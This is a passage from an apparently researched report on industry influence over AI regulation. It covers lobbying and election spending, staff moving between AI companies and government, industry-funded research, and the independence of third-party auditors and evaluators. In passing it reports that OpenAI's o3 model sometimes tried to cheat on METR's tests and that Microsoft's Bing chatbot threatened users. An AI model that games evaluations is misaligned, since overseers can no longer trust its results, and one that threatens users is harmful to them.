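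The economists used American disclosure records from 1998 to 2008 to compare lobbyists' revenue before and after a senator they had worked for left office. Revenue fell by 24 per cent on average, so a lobbyist who had been bringing in $400,000 a year would lose $96,000. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

Clients were evidently paying for a connection, but about three-quarters of the revenue remained after that connection was lost. Some of that probably came from other contacts and some from expertise. The study doesn't show whether clients got what they paid for, since a meeting with a senator does not always change a vote.

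### Moves between AI companies and government

Companies have recruited people who worked on AI policy at a high level. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who worked for Mistral, and a top aide to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer who joined Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's private forums on AI. In 2025, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October, and OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, in December.

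People have also moved from industry into government. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at Kelly's institute in 2024. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Michael Kratsios, who co-chairs the president's science council with Sacks, had worked for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

Some of these moves are riskier than others. Osborne had left government nine years before OpenAI hired him, so he can hardly have done it favours while in office, though he may still have useful contacts. Kelly's case is closer to that of the patent examiners because her institute had dealt directly with Anthropic, signing an agreement in 2024 to test its models before release. But the institute could not approve or block a model, so its officials had fewer favours to offer than officials who grant licences.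 It also signed the same kind of agreement with OpenAI on the same day.

Government staff recruited from industry could favour their old colleagues, but they could also be harder to mislead. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that technical staff in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. An AI company would welcome that, and so might the public if the extreme proposals were unworkable. Fellows whose salaries donors pay could likewise serve the donors' interests, the public's, or both.

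No one has yet repeated the patent study for AI regulators, and doing so would be difficult. Patent examiners make many thousands of similar decisions, so favours show up in the averages. The EU's AI Office supervises a small number of frontier developers and makes few comparable decisions about them. Investigators would have to compare individual decisions with the dates when the officials involved began discussing a new job.

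The temptation is likely to grow as more laws take effect. In early 2024, one interviewee predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by the industry. Another compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, when there were few experts who were independent of the industry and would remain so after working in government. In Europe, the staff of the AI Office are among the people who best understand the new duties, so developers subject to those duties have good reason to hire them.

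## What does money buy in AI policy?

AI companies and their investors also spend money on policy directly, by paying lobbyists, financing election campaigns and funding academic research. The amounts spent on lobbying and elections are mostly public, but it is much harder to find out what the money changed.

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Meta spends more on lobbying in Washington than any other big technology company, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent more than four times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier.

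| Federal lobbying in 2026 ($ million) | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.10 | 5.99 | 5.90 | 18.99 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 3.75 |

The figures come from the companies' disclosure filings, as reported by Fortune (2026), Axios (*Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026; *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026), Gold (*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026) and Infobae (*OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026).

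Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* gives a higher, widely quoted total of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter, and about $37 million since the start of 2024. But the three companies' own figures for the quarter, including $2.15 million from Nvidia, add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the others use the one in the lobbying statute. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the total exceeds the sum of their own figures. The watchdog may have added fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which the companies' figures can already include.

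These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, including children's safety for Meta and chip exports for Nvidia. Henshall (2024) noted that the amount spent on AI alone was unknown. The totals also don't show what a company asked for. Anthropic has lobbied for some rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The music industry is also fighting AI companies over copyright, and its main American trade association paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Groups concerned with civil rights or AI risk typically spend only in the low six figures, Truthout reports.

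Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks lobbying is the reason Washington has issued so few binding rules. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of Financial Times reporting, also quotes her as saying that the industry clearly lost its fight in Congress over state laws. Comparing spending with results won't show whether lobbying works, because companies lobby harder when they are in trouble. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the quarter when the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took its models offline. Lobbying could look useless in such a comparison even if it had prevented something worse.

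The sums are also small for companies of this size, but they may still be effective. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI would spend about $6 million a year. If a proposed law would cost it $1 billion, that spending would pay for itself by making the law 0.6 percentage points less likely to pass, an effect too small for any outsider to detect.

In the EU, LobbyControl's *Report Lobby League 2026* counted 173 companies and trade associations that declare spending at least €1 million a year on lobbying. The 23 largest technology companies together declare €73 million, 58 per cent more than in 2020, and Meta alone declares over €10 million, according to La Notizia's *Lobby Ue, un 2026 da record*. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reported a broader count of €151 million for the digital industry in 2025. La Notizia describes the EU's lobbying register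 as voluntary and without sanctions. After campaigners complained about errors last year, nine groups corrected their entries by nearly €48 million in total.

La Notizia also reports that 114 companies and nine civil society groups took part in consultations to prepare the Digital Omnibus, the package that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. This is good evidence of unequal access but weaker evidence that the companies caused the delay, because a Commission that had already decided to cut costs for business would also have wanted to consult companies.

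### The 2026 midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override state laws, and its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has significant backing from Anthropic, and Amodei gave it $1 million. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won.

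Other totals differ, partly because they count different things. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits. Some of that remains unspent, and Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found only $79 million of super PAC spending on House and Senate seats. The two networks' own totals, which add up to $117 million, probably include state races, such as Florida's election for governor, and may include overheads and spending by affiliated nonprofits. The published figures don't fully explain the gap.

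The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose one of the candidates, Alex Bores, as its first target, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bores is the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, uses election records to put the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.

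Bores, who wrote a state AI law, lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The loss kept Bores out of Congress, as Leading the Future had wanted, but didn't affect the law. It isn't clear that the advertising defeated him, since his supporters in the dispute over AI spent nearly twice as much as his opponents.

The campaign also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. One of these was South Carolina's Senate race, where Leading the Future spent $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit, or $4.8 million according to Stan, on a Republican who lost.

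### Why a group can lose elections and still have influence

Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent is poor evidence of influence because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had an even chance, then on average 42 would have won anyway, one more than actually did. Public First's lower rate could mean that it chose harder races.

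Money probably matters more in primaries that attract little attention. In a crowded Texas primary, one of Leading the Future's super PACs spent about $747,000 on a candidate named Gober, nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He won the nomination. But even a candidate who owes a victory to a group may not do what it wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation.

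A super PAC could deter legislators from regulating AI without winning any races. Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which used a large fund to punish politicians who favoured regulation. Suppose that 50 legislators are considering sponsoring a strict AI bill, and that each sponsor has a one-in-ten chance of facing an $8 million campaign. If all 50 sponsor it, the super PAC must pay for about five campaigns, at a cost of $40 million. If the threat deters 40 of them, it must pay for about one, at a cost of $8 million. A more effective threat requires less spending, so a low total may be a sign of success.

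The industry also has an advantage if it only wants to prevent legislation. A federal law has to pass both chambers and usually needs the president's signature. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them.

Evidence of deterrence is hard to find because nobody publishes a list of bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Researchers could check whether sponsorship of AI bills fell after the campaign against Bores more among legislators in vulnerable seats than among those in safe seats. The threat may be fading. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in the House with Public First's help. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted that members of Congress would now fear voters more than "pro-AI spending",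 according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit.

### Undisclosed money

Super PACs must name their donors, but some nonprofits that work with them don't have to. Leading the Future's nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, keeps its donors private, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal framework. Transformer found that the other side also has anonymous donors, who give to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with Public First.

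Anthropic has disclosed that it gave millions of dollars to Public First Action, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Such a condition may have little effect. If a group planned to spend $10 million on policy education and $10 million on elections, a restricted gift of $10 million could pay for all the education and free the group's other money for campaigning.

Voters may not know where the money went either. In May, Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that two of Leading the Future's super PACs had used shell companies to hide whom they were paying. Each had sent more than 90 per cent of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations that listed mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). This is an allegation, and campaigns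 sometimes hire contractors who pay other suppliers.

### Do donors get more meetings?

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a match between donations and votes is weak evidence that the money changed the votes. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who stresses innovation and competitiveness, but he may have held those views anyway. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) avoided this problem with a field experiment.

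A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. All of these members had donated to political campaigns. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were local campaign donors, and told the rest that they were local constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff joined a meeting in 12.5 per cent of cases where the office expected donors, but only 2.4 per cent where it expected constituents. When the researchers also counted other senior staff, groups described as donors were between three and four times as likely to get a meeting at that level.

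Because the description was assigned at random, only the description or chance can explain the difference. The percentages come from a small number of meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote. A legislator might listen politely to a donor and then vote as already planned, or might be persuaded by an argument that a constituent never had the chance to make.

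The result does not transfer directly to AI companies. The visitors were ordinary donors, and someone who gives $25 million might get far more attention. But the head of a leading AI developer could probably meet most legislators without donating anything, so a donation may buy more access for a little-known investor. If access does affect policy, people with neither money nor fame lose the most, such as workers rejected by an employer's software.

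### Paying for research

Companies also fund and employ many of the people who study AI's risks. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They argued that both industries funded research to improve their public image, influence universities' events and decisions, affect which questions scientists studied, and find sympathetic academics. At the four leading universities they examined, a large majority of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

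The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because tobacco companies denied a danger that their own scientists recognised, whereas independent researchers still disagree about many of AI's risks, and some AI companies publicise those risks. A professor with a company grant for work on databases may have no influence on regulation. The count also shows who took the money but not whether it changed their conclusions.

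A 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded it was harmless. A similar study of AI could compare what researchers with and without industry funding conclude about the same risk. Its results would be harder to interpret, because the evidence on AI is less settled and companies may choose to fund people who already agree with them.

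In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry about demands for strong evidence before governments regulate, because companies hold much of the evidence and can decide what to publish. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues therefore think the first rules should make companies produce and share information. They also show that recent calls for more evidence on AI closely resemble earlier statements about tobacco and climate change. But people who correctly doubted a false alarm would have used much the same words, so the resemblance is not evidence of bad faith.

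More specifically, they allege that five of the 17 researchers who wrote a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, failed to disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article's publishers later added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name the companies. Many AI researchers would have known about these roles, but a legislator who read the article might not have.

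One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the AI company World Labs, later helped lead the expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The group's report called for the kind of transparency that SB 53 now requires, not just more research.

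## Can outside auditors and evaluators stay independent?

Governments that lack the staff to check AI developers are starting to rely on private organisations to do it. Third-party evaluators test a developer's models, and auditors check whether the developer follows the law and its own safety rules. Private organisations can hire specialists faster than a new agency and pay them more. Politicians who dislike large agencies also find private checking easier to accept. The White House accord relies on it.

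A developer can influence its auditors and evaluators through the terms of their work. If it chooses the auditor, it can pass over strict ones, and if it pays the auditor, the auditor has income to lose. If it controls access to models and records, it can shut out an evaluator who criticised it last time. If it decides what the auditor may publish, others may never learn of a bad result. A developer that can end the contract at will may be able to influence the auditor without threatening it. Where enforcement depends on the auditor's report, a lenient auditor weakens the law as a captured official would. The Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA were an extreme case because they worked for the company they were checking.

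### When the audited company pays

Before 2008, banks that turned mortgages into securities paid rating agencies such as Moody's to judge how safe those securities were. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the agency with the most favourable one. The official commission on the financial crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

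Mistaken forecasts of house prices could explain many of those ratings, and plenty of people with no conflict of interest made the same mistake. Comparisons between raters are better evidence that conflicts of interest affect ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

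A large audit firm may be less independent than its size suggests. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had allowed it to keep large debts out of its accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Early in 2001 an Andersen accounting expert objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron brought in less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office that handled the account.

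Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to oversee auditors and limiting the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. A private auditor visits each factory in three seasons of the year, measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

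But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool. Each auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most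 accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Audit reports under the old system were mostly false. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but re-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the re-checks. This cluster can't be explained by plants cutting pollution only as far as the law required, or by regulatory capture producing a limit they could just meet, because in either case the re-checks would have clustered below the limit too.

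Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors.

Pollution also fell at plants in the new system. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the old system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain, since a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent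 of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Accuracy pay probably helped, because auditors reported much more pollution once it began. The changes also support each other. A higher fee does little good if the plant can pay the auditor on the side and nobody re-checks the readings.

### What carries over to AI?

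A central pool for auditors' fees would be the easiest part to copy. Illinois already plans to charge large developers the cost of administering its new AI law, and it could collect the fees the same way.

Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model, and many of their staff used to work for a developer. If four organisations are qualified and two of them have a conflict of interest, only two remain in the draw. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must normally use external evaluators for their riskiest models, but they are exempt if they have searched and found nobody qualified. Even with two candidates, an agency could choose instead of the developer, which would stop the developer from choosing an evaluator for its leniency.

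There are also few AI developers to audit. An auditor that lost one factory in Gujarat could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI auditor with five possible clients loses a fifth of its market when it loses one. The small number also makes dishonesty harder to detect, because results from half a dozen developers are too few to show a telltale cluster like the one in Gujarat.

Re-checking an evaluator's work is most effective when there is an agreed way to measure the answer. Two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same AI model, because the result depends on how skilfully each one tries to draw out dangerous abilities. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same problem, since nobody may know for years who was right. Factual questions are easier to re-check, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised and reported an incident on time.

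For those questions, occasional re-checks may be enough if the auditor has something to lose. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report carries a 60 per cent risk of dismissal, it costs the auditor $3 million on average. If the auditor would lose a licence worth $20 million when a false report was discovered, honesty is more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is above 15 per cent. Gujarat's re-check rate of 20 per cent would be enough, provided the re-checks were reliable.

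Honest audits also need a regulator that acts on them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. In Illinois, a developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest developer that needs an audit, so bad publicity may deter developers more.

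### The arrangements of 2026

In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026) describes this as a move beyond transparency, because the California and New York laws require disclosure but not audits. In September California passed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but SB 813 leaves audits voluntary. That month Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators with the same access as employees.

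| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The developer | The developer, from competent bodies with no financial tie to it | The developer, if it wants an audit; the state approves or registers auditors |
| Who pays? | Depends on their agreement | The developer may, but not according to the result | The developer may, at market rates and not according to the result |
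| Who grants access? | The developer, which promises the same access as employees have | The law gives a right to necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | The developer; SB 813 gives no right of access |
| Who may publish? | Depends on their agreement | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report | SB 813 requires no publication of individual audits |
| Who can end the contract? | The developer | The developer; no rule on dismissal or rotation | The developer; the state can also withdraw its approval of an auditor |

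Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits starting in 2028. It bans linking an auditor's payment to the results, which rules out the crudest kind of pressure. But auditors will still hope to win the next year's contract, and the act creates no licence that a dishonest auditor could lose.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict notes and copies. The developer has good reason to do this, because a stolen model could be dangerous. But an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding.

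State officials may not see the full results either, because the developer sends them a redacted report and, as DLA Piper (2026) points out, no state body has an explicit right to the full one. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain full copies sometimes, because the act exempts such copies from public records requests. The developer also partly sets the standard for its audit. The act lists the subjects that a safety framework must cover, but the developer writes the framework, and an auditor will find little to fault in a vague one.

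An early version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers more than the enacted law does. It would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a private body had certified its model, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described this as civil immunity. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

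Another change gave the state less control. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a later version of the bill would have had a state commission write both a minimum and an advanced standard. Under the final law, auditors seeking state approval propose their own tests and methods, and an agency decides whether they qualify. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

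AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. A legislative digest on CalMatters describes rules that bar auditors from auditing a company if they have a compromising financial or business tie to it, and from seeking a job there during the audit. A ban that ends with the audit would still let an auditor treat a company leniently and apply for a job there the next day.

Embedded evaluators have the best access and may notice problems that no list of documents would reveal. They also have the least legal protection, since the company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Sharing an office with the people they check could lead to the cultural capture that Kwak described among bank regulators.

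### The dispute over METR

METR, a research nonprofit, is one of the best-known evaluators of frontier models. Sacks claims that it is closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. If he is right, a law that relied on such evaluators might put people with ties to Anthropic in charge of checking both Anthropic and its rivals.

METR has close ties to the companies it evaluates. It began as part of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, and both he and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. METR also advised Anthropic on the company's first safety framework in 2023, and an evaluator may be slow to find fault with a framework it helped design.

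METR says it relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. This avoids the direct conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. But an evaluator can still depend on companies for access, without which it would have much less to publish. Refusing payment also doesn't remove conflicts from friendships or shared donors. An evaluator has to disclose these and keep the people concerned away from the relevant work.

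METR has published results that AI companies would not have welcomed. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time, which mostly ran on Anthropic's models. However, METR was studying products that anyone could buy, so no company could have prevented the trial. A critical report is better evidence of independence when it relies on access that the company can withdraw. METR came closer to this when it tested OpenAI's o3 model before release and reported that the model sometimes tried to cheat on the tests.

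METR's evaluation of GPT-5 later that year shows the limits of such access. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this and said that the condition had not applied to its other published reports. The disclosure allowed readers to treat the report with more caution, but they could not know what METR would have written without the condition.

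Sacks's accusation is difficult to test because it isn't obvious which findings would help Anthropic. A factory's owner always benefits from a low pollution reading, but a report that Claude can complete long and difficult tasks may alarm regulators and may also attract customers and strengthen Anthropic's case for regulation. One could compare how METR treats similar results from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Showing capture would require at least an evaluation that METR's ties changed and a public decision that relied on it.

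### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that private companies do the regulating as well as the checking. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019, before the company existed. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low number of accidents involving self-driving cars. It would then license private regulators, which would decide how to achieve those outcomes. Every company in the industry would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the government would audit the regulators to see whether they were achieving the outcomes.

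Hadfield and Clark think officials cannot turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough. Leaving standards to the industry would be faster, but it would hand decisions about public values to unelected people. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage regulators to invent better tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems handled them.

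Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a voluntary scheme in which a government-approved private body would certify that a developer met a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Ball is a fellow at Fathom, the group that a California Legislature analysis names as the source of SB 813. Early versions of that bill offered developers a similar bargain.

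The obvious objection to both schemes is that companies will pick the most lenient regulator. Suppose a strict regulator charges $5 million a year and requires safeguards that cost $40 million, while a lenient one charges $10 million and requires safeguards that cost $10 million. A company saves $25 million by choosing the lenient regulator, which also collects twice the fee. Duflo and colleagues saw the same incentive in Gujarat's old system, where a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business.

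Ball includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom", and Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice when a regulator misses its targets. That could work for fraud, which is common enough to measure, but it works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose each client of a strict regulator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and each client of a lenient one has a 1 in 100 chance. If each regulator has five clients, the strict one has a 95 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the lenient one still has a 60 per cent chance.

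The Gujarat remedy is hard to apply here. If the government assigned each company to a regulator, the regulators would not compete for customers, and Hadfield and Clark are counting on that competition to produce better tools. The government could let companies choose and then re-check the regulators' work itself, but it would need much of the expertise that it lacked when it turned to private regulators.

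The kind of legal protection Ball proposes would make lenient certifiers more attractive to developers, because they could offer a defence against lawsuits as well as cheaper safeguards. A developer without that protection has more reason to want a competent certifier, since it may have to pay for harm caused by problems that a poor one misses. Under California's final law, a developer can tell a court that it passed an audit, but the injured person can argue that the auditor passes every developer.

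## Which safeguards work, and is the risk of capture a reason not to regulate?

### Staff, computers and money

A government that relies on outside auditors still needs its own technical staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one. These staff also protect against information capture, because they can test a model themselves and don't have to accept the developer's account of it. Wei and colleagues call this technical capacity an urgent need, and suggest public investment in AI infrastructure and full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US government's centre for testing AI models.

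The evidence that in-house technical expertise protects regulators from capture is indirect. The Minerals Management Service and the FAA both missed dangers partly because companies knew more than they did, but those cases don't show how many engineers the agencies would have needed. Expertise alone may not be enough. According to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), public bodies must also be able to specify what they need from a supplier, check its claims and challenge it when a system fails.

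Agencies that use AI in their own work may come to depend on the companies they regulate. A regulator that ran its inspections on one developer's model, for example, would find it awkward to order that model off the market. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls this risk infrastructural capture. It recommends that agencies have the right to audit a supplier's system and the ability to switch suppliers, and that the government develop its own AI for core functions.

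Governments have invested very different amounts in technical capacity. Britain started what became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, while Congress allowed the American equivalent up to $10 million for 2024. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) rates policies highest when they specify dedicated funding and require technical, ethical and legal expertise. But a government could score well for its written policy and then leave the posts empty.

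An agency can also lose good staff if companies persuade politicians to cut its budget. The amount of enforcement can change sharply within a few years. Ayres and Braithwaite report in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that enforcement actions under the US Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak. After a public backlash, they were 30 per cent above that peak in 1984. The fall may not have been due to capture, since President Reagan had campaigned for deregulation, but it would still have benefited an industry that wanted weak enforcement.

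Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from such swings by letting it draw money from the central bank without an annual vote. In 2025 the bureau's acting head, who wanted it to do much less, declined to request the next instalment. Protected funding is therefore little use against a hostile head. It also weakens legislators' control over an agency when it makes mistakes.

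Public money would make AI policy less dependent on outside funders. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed said some government roles have no funding unless an outsider provides it. If Congress paid for its own technical fellows, neither companies nor safety donors would need to.

Having separate agencies promote and regulate an industry removes a conflict of interest that more funding can't. The results have been mixed, since the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional outlook partly survived its split in 1974. The United States has moved the other way on AI. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact in government. This matters less while the centre only tests models and can't punish anyone.

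### Disclosure

Publishing officials' meetings, gifts and investments works against influence that depends on secrecy. European commissioners must publish their meetings with lobbyists, so Corporate Europe Observatory could count how many of the meetings on AI were with companies. The United States has no such general rule.

Disclosure makes influence easier to study, but may not reduce it much. Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency rules would be enough. One thought publishing lobbyists' meetings with legislators would help only slightly. But another thought the American laws requiring lobbyists and foreign agents to register worked because the government enforced them strictly.

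Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more if the guess was too high exaggerated the value, and they exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about this incentive. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A legislator who learns that an adviser owns AI shares may also discount the advice too little, and making the adviser sell the shares avoids this problem by removing the conflict.

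### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do after they leave government. American law generally bars senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year, which makes it harder for them to sell their connections. But most of them can go straight to work for a company they regulated. The ban does little about the favours that patent examiners did for future employers, because the examiners wanted jobs and did the favours before they left.

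A ban on taking the job would address those favours directly, but could discourage good applicants. Suppose an engineer could earn $200,000 a year in government and $900,000 at an AI company. A two-year ban on working for any developer could cost the engineer up to $1.4 million. In 2023 Raymond Fisman and colleagues found that fewer new candidates ran for American state legislatures after states restricted legislators' later work as lobbyists. Engineers may respond differently, but they have more to lose than state legislators do.

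Wei and colleagues want stricter ethics rules and better enforcement, but say governments must weigh these against the need for expertise. One interviewee told them that ethics offices often don't understand the jobs in AI companies. Training those offices would cost little. Governments could also make public jobs more attractive so that fewer people leave.

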